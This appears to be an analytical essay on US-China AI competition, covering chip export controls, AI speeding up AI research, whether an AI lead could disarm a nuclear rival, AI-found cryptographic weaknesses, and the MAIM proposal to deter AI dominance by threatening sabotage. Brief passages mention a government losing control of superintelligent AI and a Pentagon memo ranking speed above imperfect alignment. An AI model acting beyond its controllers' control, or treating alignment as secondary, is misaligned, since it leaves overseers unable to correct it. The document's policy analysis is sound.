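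The best-known breach of export controls shows how hard it is to measure the effect of even one sale. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold machines for milling ship propellers, and the equipment to control them, to a shipyard in Leningrad. American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines. But the Soviet navy had begun making its submarines quieter before the machines arrived, after John Walker, an American spying for the Soviet Union, revealed how easily the US Navy could track them.

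Members of CoCom also disagreed about China. During the Korean War they adopted a longer list of forbidden goods for China than for the Soviet Union. Britain dropped the extra restrictions in 1957, partly because China could buy the same goods through the Soviet bloc. A panel of the American National Academies estimated in 1987 that the export controls had also cost the United States about $9 billion in 1985.

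The United States now has better choke points than CoCom did, since only ASML makes EUV machines and few firms can make the most advanced chips. But China is a stronger opponent than the Soviet Union, which was poor and traded little with the West. China is the world's largest manufacturer and already makes large numbers of less advanced chips. The United States has no formal successor to CoCom for this purpose. It relies on its foreign direct product rule and on private agreements with allies, and some senators want to force the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

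### What the government now says it wants

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration released in July 2025, calls for supremacy, not just a lead. It opens with Trump's statement that the United States must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance." The plan recommends checking the location of chips after export, closing gaps in the export controls on chipmaking machines, and selling complete American AI systems to allies so that they do not come to depend on Chinese ones.

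In a memorandum of January 2026, the Pentagon's chief, Pete Hegseth, ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and said he wanted them to have the newest models within 30 days of public release. He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. The memorandum is mainly about getting the military to use AI faster, which is a different problem from inventing it first.

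The White House's science and technology strategy of August 2026 sets a more modest goal for AI than either. It calls for "clear technological superiority" undersea and in space, but only for "competitive advantage" in military and other security uses of AI. It does not explain the difference, though it describes AI as a rapidly changing field. It also tells agencies to avoid contests in which a capable adversary can answer each American move with less effort, because such contests cost money without making the country safer.

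The same document accepts that mutual restraint sometimes serves American interests, citing the bans on biological and chemical weapons and on placing weapons of mass destruction in outer space. It does not propose restraint in AI, but it directs agencies to keep assessing where the country should compete, where it should deny rivals an advantage and where both sides should hold back. It also says that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks, could bring "fundamentally new opportunities and threats".

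### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

*2028* gives one of the fullest public arguments for a large and lasting lead. Anthropic expects that by 2028 AI will be able to do the work of a "country of geniuses in a data center". It argues that compute is the most important ingredient and that the United States and its allies have far more of it. It cites an analysis of published company plans, which found that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Another analysis estimated that stricter controls would give the United States about eleven times as much compute as China's AI companies. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have stayed close mainly by renting, smuggling and distilling, and that closing those routes could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months.

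In Anthropic's first scenario, the United States does this, and China cannot match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. American cyber defences improve, other countries build on American AI, and America's "overwhelming AI advantage is a powerful deterrent to aggression." Anthropic adds that a large lead would leave companies more time for safety work. In the second scenario, Chinese models are only months behind, and China puts them to use faster. China's military hackers get further into American infrastructure, even though American companies invented the technology.

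The best evidence in the paper concerns software security. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. The makers of Firefox used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have found flaws in American systems before anyone repaired them. Being first did benefit defenders, but they got that benefit with a lead of months, so the example doesn't show that the United States needs a lead of two years.

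The claim about deterrence is weaker. Anthropic does not say what China would refrain from doing, or how the United States would use better models to punish it. The American atomic monopoly was a more complete lead and a more obvious threat, but it did not stop Stalin from blockading Berlin.

Anthropic also stands to gain from the policies it recommends. It sells access to its models, competes with cheaper Chinese ones that anyone can download, and in November 2026 was registering to sell shares to the public. Weaker Chinese competitors and more exports of American AI would help its sales. Nvidia, by contrast, would gain from looser controls. China supplied about 13 per cent of its revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2025, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months before Trump eased the rules on the H200. Neither company is a neutral judge of what the controls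 achieve, though these interests do not make either one wrong.

### Whether a lost lead could be recovered

The argument with the most serious implications is that an AI lead might be permanent. Chris Brose, an executive at the weapons company Anduril, told the columnist Marc Thiessen in September 2026 that because AI builds better AI, the country that falls behind will never catch up. Anduril also has a stake in this because it sells AI-controlled weapons to the Pentagon. Anthropic similarly argues that more compute lets a laboratory run more experiments and so find better methods, and that as models do more of the research themselves, an advantage in compute should become a lasting advantage in AI.

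Suppose American companies are six months ahead of Chinese companies when AI tools double the Americans' speed. If Chinese companies continue at the old speed, then a year later the Americans will have made what used to be two years' worth of progress, and the Chinese one year's worth. China would then need eighteen months to reach the Americans' level at that point. But suppose Chinese companies get the same boost six months after the Americans did, when their models reach the level at which the American boost began. At the end of the year they are still only six months behind, because although the gap between the two countries' models has grown, China is covering it twice as fast.

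Even if AI can build better AI, a lead will become permanent only if the follower gets less help from its own AI than the leader got at the same stage. A shortage of chips could have that effect, because a Chinese laboratory whose AI was equally good at research could run fewer experiments. American companies could also keep their best research models private. But new methods spread through publications, departing employees and espionage, and distillation lets a follower skip some of the work.

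There is now good evidence that AI speeds up AI research. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, studied internal data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that help from AI probably accounted for most of the change. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

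OpenAI reported less dramatic but more specific figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). Its agents finished about 46 per cent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that serves models to customers. Work that AI does badly can slow down the whole project. If half of a project speeds up tenfold and the other half does not speed up, the project takes 55 per cent as long as before, so its speed less than doubles.

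These results support the first half of Brose's argument, that AI helps build AI. They are weak evidence about whether a follower can catch up, because they come from two American companies and nobody has published a comparable measurement for a Chinese one. A doubling in speed would make it worse to fall behind, but it would be far from enough to make a lead permanent.

### How far behind Chinese models are

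Analysts usually measure the gap by counting the months between the release of the best Chinese model and that of the first American model that did equally well on the same tests. Using an index that combines results from many tests, the research organisation Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. In May Anthropic put the gap at "at least several months" and called such estimates uncertain.

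The apparent size of the American lead can depend heavily on the test. Moonshot said that Kimi K3, which it released on 16 July 2026, performed about as well as the best American models. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the analyst Chris McGuire called it probably the most capable Chinese model and also the best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. But American and British government testers found it much weaker at hacking. It scored 32.2 per cent overall, compared with an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models (Shen 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

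A difference of 44 percentage points does not show how many months behind Kimi K3 was, because scores may rise quickly once a model learns a few crucial skills. One test described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measures whether a model can turn a software flaw it is told about into a working attack. An almost complete attack is of little use, so a small difference in ability can produce a large difference in results.

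Such estimates can be wrong in either direction. Developers can train models to do well on familiar tests, which would make a Chinese model look closer than it is. American laboratories have stronger unreleased models, so comparing public models probably understates their lead. Chinese laboratories have also begun keeping their best models to themselves, which makes the true gap harder to measure. The United States is ahead by any of these measures, but a rival could still contest its lead.

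### From better models to military power

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that inventing an important technology first matters less than diffusion, its spread through the whole economy. His best example is the decades before 1914, when Germany led in the chemical industry and much of the science behind it. The United States was better at spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries because it trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. It became the leading economic power, and the same methods later let it successfully convert its factories to war production.

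If AI is like machine tools or electricity, the country with the best model in a given year may gain little from it. Factories had electric motors in the 1890s but got most of the benefit in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt the factories around them. Ding has also argued that China is worse at spreading new technologies than at inventing them. That would favor the United States, but it would also mean that limiting China's access to the newest chips targets invention, which matters less than adoption. Anthropic partly agrees with Ding, warning that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster.

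Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on AI policy at the Pentagon under Biden, argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that a military's ability to adopt an innovation depends on how much the innovation costs and how much the organisation has to change to use it. Britain commissioned the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918. But the Royal Air Force controlled naval aircraft for most of the next twenty years and gave them a low priority, and the American and Japanese navies were well ahead by 1941.

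The United States could repeat that mistake with AI. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Pentagon's largest weapons programmes took almost twelve years on average to deliver a first usable version. A rival seven months behind would have time to catch up many times over. Smaller projects fall short too. In August 2023 the Pentagon promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years, but it delivered only hundreds.

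Anthropic disagrees that adoption has to be slow. It writes that a government could put a new ability, such as finding software flaws or coordinating a drone swarm, "onto the field in weeks, not years". This is plausible for computer attacks, because hackers can use a better model the day they get it. A drone swarm also needs drones, radios that work under jamming, and officers who trust the software enough to use it. Anthropic says China's army has already bought DeepSeek models to coordinate unmanned vehicles. This suggests that a model somewhat behind the frontier is good enough for that job.

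So a lead of months probably matters most in hacking, where the difference between American models and Kimi K3 was also large. But defenders need time to benefit from it. Firefox can update itself on most computers within days, while a water company may run the same control software for decades. If American utilities don't install repairs before Chinese or open-weight models can find the same flaws, the lead will have helped them very little.

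### Whether the controls widened the gap or helped China's chipmakers

The controls have almost certainly left Chinese companies with less compute than they would otherwise have had. Before October 2022 they could buy any chip Nvidia made. Executives at leading Chinese laboratories have since named the chip shortage as their main constraint, often contradicting Beijing's official line that the controls are futile. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money.

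The effect on the models is much harder to see. By Epoch's measure, Chinese models came within four months of American models at one point while the controls were in force. The controls may still have slowed China, which might have closed the gap entirely without them. They also take time to work. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released at the end of 2024, on about 2,000 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rules and could sell to China legally until October 2023. A shortage of chips should matter more as training runs get larger and as companies need chips to serve customers and run AI researchers.

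China's effort to make its own chips began long before the controls. The government set up a national chip fund in 2014 and announced the Made in China 2025 plan in 2015, and Anthropic cites both as evidence that the controls did not cause the effort. But the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers with no better choice, which subsidies could not do. Alibaba and Tencent had little reason to rewrite their software for Huawei's chips while they could buy Nvidia's. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. James reported that by the time the first H200s arrived in 2026, domestic chips were taking over the market.

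Chinese officials now want independence from American chips, and Beijing's refusal to let in most of the H200s suggests that loosening the controls will not change that. Beijing refused the chips even though Washington was willing to sell them and Chinese companies are short of compute. Chinese officials have reason to expect that a future American government would cut off the supply again, since it has happened twice. For the next few years, the refusal hurts China and helps keep the American lead in compute large.

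The controls have probably made compute scarcer in China now and made it more likely that China will eventually have a strong chip industry. How long the scarcity lasts depends mostly on China's progress in building chipmaking machines. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype machine that could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

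## Whether an AI lead could defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent

A country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons is very hard to conquer or blackmail, even if it is far behind in everything else. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has avoided sending troops to fight Russian forces in Ukraine. As long as China can retaliate, the United States cannot safely use even a large AI lead to coerce it over anything it considers vital. The American nuclear arsenal protects the United States in the same way if China gets ahead. But if AI could take away a rival's ability to retaliate, the country ahead in AI might be able to dictate terms, and supremacy in AI would matter about as much as American officials say it does.

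In a November 2025 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said they think so much of the debate about AI competition depends on whether an AI lead could defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. They described three ways to defeat a second strike: destroying the weapons, cutting the communications that carry the order to fire them, or shooting down the missiles in flight.

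### What a disarming strike requires

Govind Pimpale (2026), a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a country with a large AI lead could defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent by the mid-2030s. The attacker would have to find every missile submarine at sea and every truck carrying a missile. It would have to destroy them, along with the missiles in silos, before the victim's leaders decided to fire, and then shoot down any surviving missiles the victim launched. The attacker's leaders would also have to be willing to attack, and with Cold War weapons the fallout would probably have killed tens of millions of people. In Pimpale's view, no law of physics rules out any of these steps, and the expense of doing them all at once on the necessary scale has prevented them so far.

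The United States came closer to being able to defeat the Soviet nuclear deterrent during the Cold War than many people realise. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* mentions a secret 1983 government study indicating that, under generous assumptions, a new type of American missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. The US Navy could also track almost all Soviet missile submarines at the time, but no president acted on either capability.

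He thinks AI would help mainly by making engineering cheap. A country could then afford many radar satellites to look for mobile launchers and the faint surface wakes of submarines, as well as underwater drones to follow the submarines it found. Better guidance would allow much smaller warheads, which he estimates could cut deaths from millions to tens of thousands, making it easier for leaders to consider an attack. The United States has already begun work on some of the relevant systems, including radar satellites and Golden Dome, its planned missile defence system.

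Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear deterrent to defeat. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that seawater blocks radar almost completely, that submarines can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and that modern ones are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that tracking them continuously would take a huge number of underwater sensors and drones, which would need better batteries and a way to communicate through water. AI might help engineers with those problems, but it can't eliminate them. Winter-Levy also cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who thinks missile submarines will probably remain a reliable way to retaliate for at least twenty years.

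Mobile launchers look more vulnerable. American satellites and aircraft probably collect more images than analysts can study, and AI is well suited to picking out a truck of a known shape. But Horowitz points out that locating a launcher once is not enough, since it may move before a weapon arrives.

### The cost of a missile and the cost of stopping it

The cost-exchange ratio compares what one side spends on a new weapon with what the other must spend to counter it. In Pimpale's example, a new nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that can stop it costs $10 million. The defender would have to spend ten dollars for every dollar its rival spends, and would eventually have to give up. If AI reduces the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, the defence costs a tenth as much as the missiles, and the rival runs out of money first.

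The prices are only illustrations, since a real intercontinental missile costs tens of millions of dollars. But the size of the change matters, and Pimpale's evidence does not support a hundredfold fall. In the accounts of two American rocket companies, he found that research and development made up 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and finance, legal work and other administration another 21 or 22 per cent. If AI did all of that for free, the companies' costs would fall by between half and 70 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent went on making and launching the rockets. AI would have to eliminate nearly all of that as well to cut the price from $10 million to $100,000.

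He answers that much of a part's price is also engineering cost. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to tell which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its camera, housing and chips may cost only a few thousand. That makes large savings believable for some parts. But in the same article he forecasts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten, which would bring his $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile.

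The example also assumes that one interceptor is enough to stop one missile. The system Pimpale has in mind would need about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, which would cost $10 billion at his lower price and $1 trillion at his higher one. Satellites in low orbit circle the Earth about every ninety minutes, so most of them are out of range when a missile takes off. If one in 500 is close enough to hit a missile from a particular region, each additional missile launched from there at the same moment would require 500 more interceptors, which would cost $50 million at the lower price.

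That would make the shield hopeless against a full attack, but Pimpale wants it only to stop the missiles that survive a first strike. If the first strike destroys 99 of every 100, the weaker country has to spend $100 million on 100 more missiles to have one more survive. The leader can stop that one for $50 million, though it also has to buy the extra weapons to attack the other 99. So the cost of the shield depends on how well the first strike works. The United States now has 44 interceptors for this purpose, and Pimpale gives each a 55 per cent chance of hitting. At that rate, the United States would have to fire six at one warhead for a 99 per cent chance of stopping it.

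Pimpale also assumes that the weaker country gets no benefit from AI. This is probably wrong for China, whose models have been about seven months behind American ones. Even a country a year or two behind would get cheap engineering after that delay and could use it to build cheaper missiles and decoys. Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to build everything it needed. The lead would have to last at least that long, and nobody has yet shown that an AI lead can.

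### Fearon on rehearsal, countermeasures and auctions

The political scientist James Fearon gives the best reply to this kind of argument, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He objects that people who worry about AI often assume it has whatever ability their argument needs. If someone proposes a way to protect a missile force, they imagine an AI clever enough to get around it. He thinks it is more useful to ask what even a superintelligent system would struggle to do.

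One such task is predicting how well a disarming strike would work. Thousands of steps would have to go right on the first attempt, and nobody could rehearse them against the real target. Air traffic control is also complicated, but its operators run it every day and fix what goes wrong. A military planner would have only simulations, built on assumptions about an enemy who is trying to mislead. AI might improve the simulations, but the planner would have no good way to check whether it had. Lalwani makes the same point in the extracts published by Rodriguez, the interviewer. If a president heard that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty, Lalwani asks, would the president believe it and be sure enough to attack?

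The weaker country also has many cheap ways to respond. It can build decoys, move its launchers at random, cover roads with netting or keep more submarines at sea. A colleague suggested to Fearon that Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal and the United States could put them in Lake Superior, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow. Nuclear weapons also don't have to arrive by missile. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that would pass beneath any missile shield, apparently in part because the United States left the ABM Treaty.

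Fearon compares conventional wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which the sides bid by accepting more and more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares most can keep bidding even after its army has lost. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 per cent as many people as the United States. But the survival of his government matters far more to Kim Jong Un than its overthrow does to any American president, so he can outbid the United States. The United States would face the same problem even with brilliant AI and an economy ten times its present size.

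This argument is strongest for large and varied arsenals such as Russia's. It is weaker for North Korea, which has only about 50 warheads and no submarines that can safely hide in the open ocean. Moderate improvements in finding launchers and stopping missiles might be enough to disarm it. Partial success could also matter in a contest over who will accept more risk. If defenses reduced the leading state's expected losses from twenty cities to two, that state might accept more risk, as Kroenig's theory of brinkmanship predicts. Fearon grants that AI could improve a first strike in this way, but he expects the other side to restore its deterrent if it has time.

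He also accepts that AI could matter in conventional war. For example, better targeting could help China disable American forces around Taiwan. The United States could lose that war without being in danger of invasion, so an AI lead may be worth having to protect allies and partners even if it does little to make American territory safer.

### The limits of computation

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, makes a stronger claim in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). As Fearon reports it, Geist uses results from theoretical computer science to argue that some problems an attacker must solve are beyond any physically possible computer, including a quantum one. His main example is sensor fusion, which means combining readings from many sensors into a single picture.

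The difficulty is deciding which readings belong to the same object. Suppose a radar satellite and an underwater microphone each detect ten things. There are about 3.6 million ways to pair the ten radar readings with the ten sounds. Computers can quickly find the best pairing for two sensors, but a third sensor that also detects ten things raises the number of combinations to about 13 trillion, and no known method always finds the best one quickly. Each decoy adds another object to match, and a well-made decoy may give the same readings as the real thing, and then no amount of computing can tell them apart.

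Computers often find good answers to problems of this kind without checking every possibility. Air defence systems, for example, constantly match radar readings and usually do it well enough. So a proof that the problem is hard in general does not show that an attacker could never find a particular country's submarines. But the attacker would need to be more reliable than air defence systems are, because it could lose several cities if the attack went slightly wrong. Geist's argument about deception is more convincing because it concerns missing information. A better AI can get more out of the data it has, but the weaker country partly controls what those data contain.

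### The arithmetic of reliability

A single missile submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker has to judge its chance of destroying every target, which is much lower than its chance of destroying any one target. If it has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 weapons, and the results are independent, its chance of destroying them all is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, and on average one weapon survives.

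| Chance of destroying each weapon | All of 10 weapons | All of 100 weapons | All of 300 weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

Few complicated weapons work 99 per cent of the time, even in tests. The table also shows why a small arsenal is much more vulnerable than a large one, and why a country that fears a first strike can make itself much safer by building more launchers or decoys.

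Missile defence improves the attacker's odds. If it stops nine of every ten surviving missiles, each weapon's chance of surviving and getting through falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. With 100 weapons, the chance that none gets through rises from 37 per cent to about 90 per cent. This is why Pimpale thinks missile defence would make the scheme workable. An attacker that chose to start such a war would still have about a one in ten chance of losing at least one city.

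The assumption of independence matters as much as the percentages. Suppose that before the attack, hackers have a 50 per cent chance of cutting the links between a country's leaders and all its nuclear forces, and that no weapon can be launched in time if they succeed. If the hacking fails, the attacker still has the 37 per cent chance from the table. Its overall chance of complete success is therefore 68 per cent, even though it is no better at finding submarines.

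Failures can be linked on the attacker's side too. A single software error might send hundreds of missiles slightly off course, or make every satellite mistake the same kind of decoy for a submarine. In the extreme case, the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying all 100 weapons and a 1 per cent chance of destroying none. The average number of survivors is still one, as when the results were independent. But the attack is much more likely to succeed completely, and if it fails, the attacker faces the entire arsenal.

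### Command links and the weaknesses in cryptography

A hacker who cut a country's command links would not necessarily prevent it from retaliating. Each British missile submarine carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter which, by most accounts, would have passed authority to launch to other commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the military leadership did not respond. Fearon adds that the effect of a computer attack would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the links came back. A sudden loss of communications would also warn the country that an attack might be coming.

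He wrote in September 2025 that he would be surprised if there were no clever ways to make nuclear communications impenetrable. He suggested separating the most important computers from other networks and combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes.

Fifteen months later, part of that confidence looked less secure. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or describe their methods. They said the weaknesses had always existed, were not an immediate threat to the public, and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

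The US government had already reacted on 2 December, when the National Security Agency, which protects the government's secret communications, urged the owners of National Security Systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. Tsai (2026) collected the early responses in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. British officials confirmed the discovery but saw "no immediate threat". Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, advised people to assume the warning covered anything that uses RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, the usual ways for two computers that have never shared a secret to agree on one over the internet. Prince was giving advice about what to replace, and did not say exactly what the models had broken.

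The discovery does count against Fearon's general faith in encryption. Cryptographers trust an algorithm mainly because many clever people have tried to break it and failed, and AI has now found something they missed. It is reasonable to expect more such findings. By law, National Security Systems include those that command military forces, so the NSA's warning applies in principle to nuclear communications. But it also covers many other systems, and neither the NSA nor the companies said anyone could read, block or forge a launch order.

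Nuclear forces also have less need for public-key cryptography, the most exposed kind. A bank needs it to communicate securely with strangers, but a navy can give its submarines secret keys before they sail. Systems that share keys in advance use symmetric ciphers, the most common of which is AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described a new attack on AES, but it worked only on a deliberately weakened version and did not threaten any system in use. Governments do not disclose how they protect launch orders, so outsiders cannot tell how much either discovery matters to nuclear forces.

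The random tables are safer still. If a table is truly random, as long as the message, and used only once, the text an enemy intercepts fits every possible message of that length equally well. The mathematician Claude Shannon proved this in the 1940s, and no improvement in AI can change it. The weak point is the people who handle the tables. John Walker, an American who spied on his own navy, sold the Soviet Union the keys to its cipher machines for about seventeen years.

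To prevent retaliation, an attacker who can read a rival's messages must still block the launch order or send a false one. Breaking encryption is little help in blocking an order, which requires jamming a radio signal or destroying a transmitter. An attacker who could also break the codes that prove a message is genuine might be able to forge an order. A more likely danger is that old messages about maintenance, supplies and crews would reveal where submarines usually go. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read once they can.

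The episode is some evidence that a lead in codebreaking may not last long. Two companies made such discoveries separately within months, and they pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones. If a Chinese laboratory can do the same soon afterwards, a secret flaw will not stay secret for long. Russia and China also learned from the public warning that they ought to replace their older algorithms, and anyone can use the new American standards for free. Washington could have tried to keep the discovery for its own spies, but it issued the warning and gave up some of that advantage to protect American systems.

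### How the belief alone could cause harm

A country can become dangerous merely by believing that it might lose its deterrent. Pimpale expects such a country to build more weapons, give its leaders less time to decide, and rely more on launching at the first warning of an attack. It might also attack the rival's AI industry. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues more generally that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right.

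A rival government that wants at least 60 warheads to survive any attack needs 120 if it expects to lose half its force, and 600 if it believes AI will let the United States destroy nine-tenths. The United States will then have to face the extra 480 warheads even if AI never gains that ability. China has been expanding its arsenal for years, and commercial satellite photographs showed about 300 new silos in its western deserts in 2021. Fear of American missile defences and precision weapons was probably one of several reasons, long before anyone could know whether AI would make either much better.

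Launching on warning is riskier because warning systems make mistakes, as the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 showed. Suppose a serious false alarm happens once every ten years. If officers have time to check, perhaps one such alarm in 1,000 leads to a launch. If their government has told them that waiting means losing everything, perhaps one in 20 does. Over thirty years, the chance of an accidental nuclear war would be about 0.3 per cent in the first case and 14 per cent in the second. These invented numbers illustrate how an American advantage could make Americans much less safe even if it was never used.

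Fearon considers a deliberate surprise attack unlikely, because few political goals would justify the gamble. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, warns that a state that thinks its deterrent is about to fail may feel it has to attack while it still can. American officials had similar thoughts about the Soviet Union between 1949 and 1954, even though the United States was the stronger side.

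In the extracts published by Rodriguez, Winter-Levy explains that the danger depends on how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage compared with how fast the threatened country can adapt. Satellites, underwater sensors and interceptors take years to build, and other governments can see them, so the threatened country has time to respond. But the United States could also use AI to get much more information from the images and signals it already collects. It could do this quickly and without outsiders knowing, although the armed forces would still need time to test the system and train people to use it. Such secrecy would make a real window of vulnerability more likely, and it would also give China and Russia reason to fear one even if there were none.

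A treaty could limit the danger by capping interceptors, satellites or the computing power that armed forces use for research. Pimpale doubts that the leading country would sign, arguing that only the weaker side would gain. But the leading country would gain too, because its rival would have fewer warheads and less reason to launch on a false alarm. The United States accepted limits on its defences in the ABM Treaty even though it was ahead.

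### Why confidence makes states more careful

Horowitz argues that the more confident a country is that it can retaliate, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways in its own nuclear forces. A government that expects its submarines to survive an attack can wait for a person to check an alarm, but one that fears losing its ability to retaliate in the first ten minutes has a reason to let a machine detect the attack, and perhaps respond to it.

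AI's judgment of nuclear attacks is particularly uncertain because there have been almost none for it to learn from. Engineers would have to train it on simulations, and an enemy might try to fool it. People also tend to trust new machines too much, which psychologists call automation bias. In 2003 American crews operating Patriot missiles in Iraq shot down friendly aircraft, partly because they trusted a system that had misidentified the planes. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly doubted a computer warning of an American missile attack, but an officer with a far more impressive computer might trust a false warning.

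Horowitz thinks AI could sometimes reduce the danger, since a system that recognised a real launch sooner would give leaders more time to think. Armed forces also want their weapons to work and dislike giving up control over them, so they may automate more slowly than alarmed outsiders expect. He thinks the greatest danger comes early, when people trust the technology more than its abilities justify. Later, they may trust it too little and miss errors it could have warned them about.

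Horowitz supports his claim about confidence by comparing countries. The United States, which trusts its submarines, said in 2022 that it would keep a human in the loop for decisions about using nuclear weapons. The head of its bomber force said in 2016 that he liked having a crew aboard an aircraft that could carry nuclear weapons. Russia has pursued Poseidon, which has no crew, and Russian sources have speculated about nuclear bombers without pilots. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and Pakistan could also be tempted by automation because their forces are more vulnerable.

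Russia is an awkward example because it has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals and could almost certainly retaliate. Horowitz explains its behaviour by its weaker conventional forces, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. He also notes that autocrats often distrust their soldiers and so may prefer machines. Both explanations could be right, and it is hard to distinguish between them with so few nuclear states. He admits that there is too little evidence so far to test any theory about AI and nuclear stability.

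If he is right about confidence, an American attempt to gain the ability to disarm China could lead China to hand more of its nuclear warning and launch decisions to software. The safety of American cities would then depend partly on how well that software worked.

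## The proposal to deter AI dominance by threatening sabotage

A government that expects a rival's AI to leave it defenceless has a reason to sabotage the rival's project before it succeeds. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of such sabotage to keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang has since become head of AI at Meta. Under their proposal, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that seeks dominance through AI should expect its rivals to disable its project. If the paper is right, trying to gain supremacy in AI would make the United States less safe, at least until it succeeded.

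### How the threat is supposed to work

The three men are concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If only one government had it, that government might invent weapons no rival could resist. It might also lose control of the system, which would endanger its allies as well as its enemies.

Rivals first have to detect the project. Frontier AI needs data centres so large and hot that they are hard to hide, and intelligence agencies already spy on foreign laboratories. Governments then have to make clear what they would not tolerate. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems design the next generation of AI without human researchers.

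If a rival goes ahead anyway, the sabotage starts small and secret. It can escalate to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to stop. A government that foresees this should decide not to bid for dominance, and should accept inspections that prove it is not doing so.

Hendrycks and colleagues deny recommending attacks. They think states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone writes a theory about it, and they want governments to make these threats more predictable by discussing thresholds, agreeing on ways to verify compliance, and leaving AI projects open to disruption.

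The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction, a Cold War term for mutual vulnerability. But unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM threatens an attack on a project that has not yet harmed anyone. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this difference, calling MAIM preemption and comparing it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

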